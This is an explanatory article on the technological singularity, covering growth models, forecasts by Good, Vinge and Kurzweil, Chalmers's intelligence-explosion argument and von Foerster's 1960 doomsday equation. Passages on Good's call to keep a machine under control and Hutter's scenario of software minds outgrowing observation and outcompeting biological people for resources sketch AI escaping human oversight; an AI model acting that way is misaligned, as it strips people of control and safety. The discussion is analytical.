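# The technological singularity: accelerating growth and the forecast of a divided humanity

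## What the singularity forecast claims, and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology advances so fast that human life changes in ways earlier experience cannot predict. Most writers who expect it think the cause will be machines more intelligent than people, because such machines could take over invention. Some also forecast that humanity will divide into people who adopt the new technology and people who refuse it.

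Neither forecast implies the other. Progress could accelerate enormously without dividing people, if everyone adopts the results or nobody has a real choice about them. People could also divide bitterly over a technology that advances at an ordinary pace, if some of them find it objectionable and refuse it.

The word "singularity" has several meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, including accelerating change in general, the intelligence explosion (the idea that machines able to design better machines would start a runaway rise in intelligence), and a horizon past which nobody can predict. Another is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The list also includes progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find plausible. Critics have still dismissed the whole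 idea as unphysical because of that last meaning.

### Doubling times and the growth rule

In exponential growth, the time a quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, never changes. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every one to two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip calculates by turning very large numbers of them on and off. According to Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Gordon Moore's first version, in 1965, had the number doubling every year, the Intel executive David House later changed the doubling time to 18 months, and Moore himself settled on two years in 1975. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

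Forecasters also track the doubling time of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Moore's law came first, and it shaped the idea of the singularity. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the law as a template for technological progress as a whole.

One rule covers exponential growth and its faster and slower relatives:

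dx/dt = c·x^(1+e)

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is its gain per unit of time, c is a positive constant, and e is a number that sets the type of growth (not the base of natural logarithms). Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, c·x^e, and the three cases follow from that.

- If e = 0, the percentage rate is the same at every size. Growth is exponential, and x is finite at every date.
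- If e is above 0, the percentage rate rises as x rises. Growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If e is below 0, the percentage rate falls as x rises, and growth is slower than exponential. With e = −1 it is a straight line.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies this rule to AI systems that help build their successors. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies it to the world economy. The notation differs, but both use the equation that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960.

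Roodman retells von Foerster's explanation of why a percentage growth rate would depend on population size. Two populations that each grow by 1 percent a year without contact also grow by 1 percent a year combined, so exponential growth needs no interaction between members. Once people copy each other's inventions, a larger population gives each member more to copy, which pushes e above 0. Competition for land or food pushes e below 0. The sign of e depends on which effect is stronger.

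A logistic curve does not follow the rule. It begins like an exponential, but a braking term slows it as it nears a ceiling. All three curves in the table start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. The hyperbolic curve has e = 1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.82 |
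| 19 | 3.73 | 20 | 3.70 |
| 20 | 4 | no value | 3.96 |
| 40 | 16 | no value | 14.4 |
| 60 | 64 | no value | 40.7 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 92.0 |

The date at which a hyperbolic formula ends is very sensitive to e. With e = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula ends after twice the length of the first doubling, which is year 20 in the table. With e = 0.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long, so a first doubling of ten years puts the end at about year 149. A small error in estimating e from patchy data can therefore move the forecast by decades.

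### What happens at the singular date

Ord works through a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems do all the research needed to keep Moore's law going, and they run on the chips they improve. Every doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of their research, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months.

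After two years the chips are twice as fast as at the start, after three years four times, and after three and a half years eight times. Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The speed relative to the start is x = 4/(4 − t), with t in years. One day before the four-year mark x is 1,461, and one second before it x is about 126 million.

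At t = 4 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no answer. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. After that, the formula's answers are absurd. At t = 5, for example, the chips run at minus four times their original speed. No real chip becomes infinitely fast, so the formula must leave out something that makes real speeds depart from it by year 4 at the latest.

Ord notes that physicists commonly read singularities as signs of where a model must break down. The formula does not describe what happens after that point. Roodman, whose fit to economic history also goes to infinity, thinks the extrapolation could point to a great increase in output, or to an implosion if growth undermines something it depends on, such as natural resources.

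Kurzweil rejects the infinite reading of the singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explains that his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, the surface past which an outside observer can hardly see, where densities are large but not infinite. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) instead defends the infinite limit as a definition because it is less ambiguous than the alternatives, and adds that such a model can fit growth well over a limited interval even if it fails elsewhere.

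That defence is fair. If Solomonoff's formula held for 20 doublings, a millionfold increase, it would fail only in the last two minutes of the four years. But the twentieth doubling would also have to take two minutes, and nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips that quickly.

This is a general obstacle. Each round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If that time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Ord shows that this holds however large the gain per round, and concludes that a true mathematical singularity is harder to reach than the usual equations suggest.

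This offers little reassurance, because a quantity can be finite at every date and still outrun any exponential. One example is a quantity that squares itself every year (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536). Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. Doublings that take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on behave the same way, because those fractions add up without limit. So shrinking doubling times alone do not prove that a mathematical singularity lies ahead, and the absence of one does not rule out a singularity in the everyday sense.

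### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The usual objection to all this is that growth in the real world levels off. The logistic equation describes how:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L)

L is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. While x is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth per year is greatest when x reaches half of L, then falls towards zero.

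In the table, the logistic curve is only 1 percent below the exponential after 20 years. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 2 or 3 percent could not tell from those 20 years whether the quantity will level off at 100 or pass 1,000.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that better measurement does not always help. They construct S-shaped curves in which growth starts to slow only at half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 then coincide exactly until the lowest starts to slow, so even perfect data from before that point could not be used to locate any of the ceilings. The same problem can arise with sales of a new product, which come at first from enthusiasts. If the general public behaves differently, the early sales figures carry no information about it.

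A fitted logistic curve tends to level off too early and too low. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a study of 35,000 fits to simulated data and warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues give oil as their example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of papers announced that the peak was imminent.

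Modis nevertheless thinks the S-curve is enough to refute Kurzweil. He argues that every exponential in nature eventually turns out to be the first part of an S-curve. Something like this must be right for material growth. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run. It is less clear whether knowledge has a comparable limit.

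Modis also claims to know roughly how much growth remains. He calculates that an S-curve falls visibly short of the matching exponential, by about 15 percent, once it has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. By his account, the ceiling of a trend that still looks exponential but already has serious effects on society is 7 to 14 times its present level. The 13 percent figure is sound arithmetic. The rest depends on his assumption that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, which the logistic equation does not support. His S-curve for transistors does not independently confirm this estimate either, because he constrained it to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s.

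Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he holds that new technologies replace exhausted ones and keep the overall trend exponential. Modis answers that the overall trend is a larger S-curve. We cannot tell from early data who is right, for the reasons that Sandberg and colleagues give, so the argument has to depend on what drives and limits progress.

### Why an exponential has no "knee"

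In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts almost unnoticed and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". A blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), objected that an exponential curve has no knee. Modis agrees and calls the point trivial to demonstrate.

When a quantity grows exponentially, its growth seems to have exploded recently wherever the chart stops. If the quantity doubles every ten years and the chart's top edge is its latest value, the line seems to hug the bottom and then shoot upwards. It passes a tenth of the chart's height about 33 years before the right-hand edge, because growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings. On a chart drawn the same way but ending a century later, the bend is again about 33 years before the edge.

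A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, removes the illusion by turning an exponential into a straight line. Faster-than-exponential growth bends upwards, as Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains, and a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens. Even hyperbolic growth has no moment of sudden take-off. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) shows that its percentage rate climbs steadily throughout. Unlike exponential growth, however, hyperbolic growth has an end date built into its formula.

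Kurzweil conceded in 2006 that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but replied that its effect on the world changes as it grows. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. The three doublings from 10 million to 80 million nodes look identical on a logarithmic chart, but they mattered far more.

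This is a reasonable reply, but it means that an exponential trend alone is not enough to date the singularity. The forecaster has to take a threshold from elsewhere, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculate when the trend will cross it. If the true threshold is a thousand times higher than the forecaster's figure, the crossing comes ten doublings later, which is a delay of 20 years at Moore's rate of two years per doubling.

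## The original formulations: von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The earliest known comparison of human history to a singularity comes from a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing and game theory who died in February 1957. Ulam (1957) finished a draft that December, and the American Mathematical Society published the tribute in its *Bulletin* in 1958. The comparison does not mention a machine that thinks at least as well as a person, which is the threshold in most singularity forecasts.

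Ulam recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He writes that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

Ulam describes the conversation in only that one sentence. He was paraphrasing, and he does not make clear which of the two men thought of the comparison. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in abstract science because entirely different things occupied their minds. The passage is about how people live and what they care about, and nothing in it suggests machines more intelligent than humans.

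Mathematicians call a point an "essential singularity" of a function if the function comes arbitrarily close to every value in any region around the point, however small. A page later, Ulam borrows another term from the same branch of mathematics. He writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history led him to forecast by "a sort of analytic prolongation", which means extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. If Ulam chose both terms with care, the singularity is where that kind of extrapolation fails. But "essential singularity" may have been only a turn of phrase between two mathematicians.

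Von Neumann's own *Can We Survive Technology?* points to a different worry, about a limit on safety rather than on technological progress. He argued that the industrial revolution had stayed reasonably safe because it could keep spreading over more territory, and that it began to run out of room in the first half of the twentieth century.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of machines that improve machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this could end in utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of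 serving people.

Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make.

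Quotations often stop there, but Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not regard this as a reason to wait. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but large teams design computers, and they rely on the work of thousands of other people. A machine could outthink any individual engineer and still improve computers more slowly than the whole industry does. Running copies of the machine would reduce this difference, and Solomonoff, who modeled ever-faster chips, also considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. But Good's conclusion would then depend on having enough hardware to run the copies, which his definition does not guarantee.

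Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He also wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society in an unimaginable way. A limit to prediction was therefore part of the idea from the start, although he did not emphasize it.

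### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made that limit central. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first published attempt at the subject. In it, he compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which physicists call a singularity. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's description of a singularity as a place where the laws of science and our ability to predict break down.

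Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its standard form. He defined the singularity as a point where people must discard their models and "a new reality rules". The cause would be the creation of intelligence greater than human, which he thought could happen in four ways:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, perhaps together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
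- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge grouped the networks and the close links as intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence instead of building a separate intelligent machine. He thought amplification was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

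Having several routes gave Vinge more confidence that one would succeed. But the routes are not fully independent, because by his own account all but the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware. He based his date mainly on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within the next thirty, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

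Vinge argued by analogy that there would be a break with the past. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine the consequences of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. He saw an early sign of this among science-fiction writers, who found that their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

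Vinge wrote that von Neumann, in Ulam's sentence, still seemed to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. If people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware performance would level off. The world would then have very powerful computers that never "wake up", and he thought people might remember the period as a golden age.

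### Kurzweil's period and date

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that human life changes irreversibly. He expects people to merge with their machines during this period, and he bases its timing on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially.

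In the book, Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. By 2045, he estimates, the machine intelligence created in a single year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates refer to different events, so Kurzweil's later date doesn't make him more cautious. Vinge expected the first intelligence greater than human between 2005 and 2030. The nearest equivalent in Kurzweil's forecast is a human-level machine in 2029, one year before the end of Vinge's window. They disagree mainly about what happens afterwards.

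### Where the ideas conflict

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools, each with a mild core claim and a stronger one. The discussion forum LessWrong links one school to each of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good.

- *Accelerating change.* Technological change feeds on itself, so it will be faster than our experience leads us to expect. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which forecasters can date future technologies fairly well.
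- *Event horizon.* Minds more intelligent than ours will make the future very strange. The strong claim is that nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict it at all.
- *Intelligence explosion.* Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away.

The core claims can all be true together, but the strong claims conflict, and Yudkowsky objected to people who blended them. Someone who extends today's computing trend past the first superhuman machine makes a prediction that the event-horizon school rules out. They also assume that superhuman researchers would not speed up the trend, which contradicts the intelligence explosion.

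Kurzweil's dates show how large the second conflict is. If machines reach human level in 2029 and take over chip research, Solomonoff's model, with a first doubling of two years, reaches its limit in 2033. If the doubling time instead stays at two calendar years, speed doubles only eight times between 2029 and 2045, a 256-fold increase. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter remarks that if Solomonoff's argument is right, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through sudden acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

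A smooth curve after 2029 is still possible. Factories and experiments might continue to limit the pace even when machines do all the thinking. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, so the historical trend already includes some of this feedback. But Kurzweil would then need to explain why far better researchers speed up research so little, and he cannot do that from the past trend alone.

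Kurzweil's conflict with Vinge is partly about what one is trying to predict. A weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, a forecaster might predict the total amount of computing in 2045 without knowing what superhuman minds will do with it. But Kurzweil predicts much more than totals, and Vinge's objection has force against those other predictions.

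Vinge himself does not apply the objection consistently. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University reproduces, he said things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Yet his 1993 paper describes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange information far faster than speech allows. Only a weaker claim is defensible, namely that superhuman minds would make many detailed predictions unreliable, though some general ones might still hold.

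The computer scientist Amnon Eden's formula for a singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Discontinuity means a break with earlier history, comparable to the rise of human beings. Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and a break in human affairs but not superintelligence. Kurzweil describes acceleration and superintelligence, but his smooth curves leave little room for a sudden break. Vinge includes all three elements, and so does Good, although in Good's argument the acceleration starts only once the superintelligent machine exists.

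### Good's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

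1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of desire, or active prevention. A nuclear war or a lasting ban could therefore stop the singularity without refuting the argument. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that a lack of desire is the most likely defeater, though neither considers it very likely.

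The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give an earlier version as a talk and complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. The published definitions partly address his complaint, but they assume that people, mice and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

**There will be AI.** Chalmers gives two arguments for this. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

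The classic objections to artificial intelligence target this premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the premise does not require an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers might build a device that uses them too.

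John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids it by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone. This is reasonable here, because a machine that designs better machines would change the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that something non-physical in the mind steers the brain and that nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question entirely settled.

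**If there is AI, there will be AI+.** Whether this is true depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Copying a brain into a computer is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning procedure or let it run for longer.

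Of the three premises, this is the hardest to attack once one grants that human-level AI is possible. An opponent could argue that humans happen to be at or near the maximum possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level, but either would be a remarkable coincidence.

**If there is AI+, there will be AI++.** This premise describes Good's intelligence explosion, in which each system creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed step, and enough steps lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

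If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the process reaches 100 times human intelligence, Chalmers's example threshold for superintelligence, in 49 generations. In his illustration of diminishing returns, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Both processes begin with the same 10 percent gain, so observing the first improvement would not tell us which one was under way.

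The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers. Thorstad (2022) challenges it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that Chalmers has not made them plausible. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to a symposium of 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of them focused on the thesis.

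Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers shows that the argument requires only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a better programming system. If other abilities rise along with programming, they will explode too. This conclusion is narrower than Good's. Scientific ability may well rise with programming ability, but Chalmers finds it less plausible that happiness would, and he expects wisdom to track intelligence less closely than the ability to calculate does.

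The first two premises are reasonable if one accepts that the brain is a physical system and grants Chalmers a timescale of centuries. The third is an empirical claim about how quickly improvements become harder to find, so no definition of intelligence can establish it.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

Vinge distinguished between better minds, the subject of Good's argument, and faster minds, the subject of Solomonoff's. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times our speed, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge doubted that speed could replace it, because a dog's mind running at very high speed might have a thousand years of experience without arriving at one human insight.

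Either kind of growth could happen alone, but they work well together. Chalmers imagines machines that each take two years of their own time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Their speed rises as in Solomonoff's model, but the explosion does not need speed to become infinite. If speed stopped rising after ten doublings, which take almost exactly four years, each later generation would take about 17 hours. The remaining 39 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take four weeks.

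That calculation assumes that building a new generation requires only thinking. If each generation also needed three months of manufacturing or experiments, the last 39 would take nearly ten years, even with the same gain in intelligence at each step.

Hutter asks who would notice such changes. He imagines a society of software minds inside computers (the insiders) and biological people who watch from outside (the outsiders). At first, the outsiders see thinking speed up. They can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Insiders might slow down to talk to them, though a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Eventually the outsiders can measure little more than broad physical quantities, and Hutter doubts they could still connect these with intelligence.

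He supports this by pointing out that efficient minds have good reasons to compress their data, and that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise to anyone who does not know how to unpack them. An extremely advanced society might therefore look like noise from outside.

The insiders might also notice surprisingly little. If their thoughts, clocks and surroundings all speed up equally, life inside feels the same, and only the outside world seems to slow down. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. The question is reasonable if thought only gets faster, but insiders could notice an improvement in its quality by comparing what they can now prove or invent with what they couldn't before.

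The outsiders' fate depends on where the computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. The outsiders then have to compete for resources with far more capable minds, and Hutter thinks they could probably do no more than flee for a short time.

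He also doubts that people could keep up by connecting their brains to computers, as Vinge hoped. The artificial part of such a mind could keep growing while the biological part could not, so the brain would eventually become superfluous. Chalmers similarly expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. If they are right, intelligence amplification and separate machines would have much the same outcome, and either would make outsiders of people who want to remain biological.

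### The dated forecasts

Predicted dates for the singularity come mostly from extending trends in computer hardware; none of the arguments above contains a date. Chalmers considered hardware trends a poor guide because he thought software was the bigger obstacle. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The table also includes two forecasters not yet discussed. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends in 1996 and later abandoned both the date and the method. The open forecasts will be hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as human-level intelligence, and because several technology executives claimed in 2026 that the singularity had already begun.

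| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not in the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1988 | Enough computing power for human-level AI by 2010 | No human-level AI by 2010; the verdict on computing power depends on how one measures the brain |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
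| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |

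## Historical growth curves that reach infinity at a fixed date

The hardware trends behind most of these dates go back little more than a century. Another argument for a singularity is that human population, output or invention has for thousands of years followed a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. If so, a singularity would continue that trend, and forecasters could calculate its date from the historical record.

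The American historian Henry Adams proposed an early curve of this kind. In 1904 he observed that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840, and generalized this into a "law of acceleration" for technology. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, Adams later extended the law to thought itself and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His coal figures could not support any such date, because output that doubles every ten years grows exponentially and never reaches infinity in a finite time.

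### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

In November 1960, *Science* published a fit to population data that produced an end date. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began with the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth. This holds for fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose numbers follow a logistic curve, but they argued that it may not hold for people, because people communicate.

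The argument uses game theory, the mathematical study of conflict and cooperation. Animals that cannot communicate well have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions that grow until humanity in effect acts as a single player against nature. If a bigger coalition plays better, the growth rate rises with the number of people.

To test this, von Foerster and his two students collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and left out figures that seemed merely to repeat one another. They then calculated which constants gave the closest fit:

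N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. In the growth rule dx/dt = c·x^(1+e), this exponent corresponds to an e of about 1.01. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7 percent.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

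The paper claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the end date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In a playful aside, it also runs the formula backwards and finds that the human population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. So the formula already failed badly when extended to dates before the period of the data.

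The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Formula divided by UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 0.93 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 0.96 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 16 |

### When and why population left the curve

Experts give different dates for when population growth departed from the hyperbolic curve. Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population growth peaked in the early 1960s. Korotayev finds in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that population began to diverge from the hyperbola in the early 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy only began to falter around 1993.

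These dates are compatible because a population can match the formula in size but not in growth rate. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the population becomes infinite, which is 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2 percent in 1977 and 2.7 percent in 1990. Actual growth averaged about 2 percent between 1960 and 1975, which was faster than the formula required, and by 1975 the population was about 12 percent larger than the formula gave. Growth then fell below the required rate, and by about 1993 the excess had disappeared.

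In between, the formula looked more accurate than it was. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists his 1987 contribution to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct that there were more people than the formula predicted, but by then the population had been growing more slowly than the formula predicted for about a decade.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to do so. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

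Human biology would have stopped the population from following the curve soon afterwards anyway. Around 1980, Kenya had one of the fastest-growing populations in the world, at about 4 percent a year. To match the formula, the whole world would have had to grow faster than that from 2002. By the middle of 2025, the world's population would have had to double in about eight months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

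The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Even if the end date is moved later by the full margin of error, five and a half years, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

### What von Foerster meant by the date

According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Von Foerster and colleagues call in the closing pages for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

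Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks that readers who treat it as a failed prediction miss its purpose. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha explains that von Foerster wanted to show, tongue in cheek, that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself. Von Foerster also wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

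MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted in print how much of the paper was for show. His archived papers show that the authors originally planned to have humanity "choke" to death, but changed the word to "squeezed". When *Science* sent him a reader's joke letter that it planned to publish, he took it seriously and wrote a withering reply, which he then had to revise in a hurry.

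But von Foerster took the mathematics seriously. When mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", he and his students defended both the calculations and the conclusions. Most plausibly, they believed in the historical pattern, considered the end point impossible, and used the contrast to argue for some form of birth control. If so, the fall in birth rates is roughly what they wanted.

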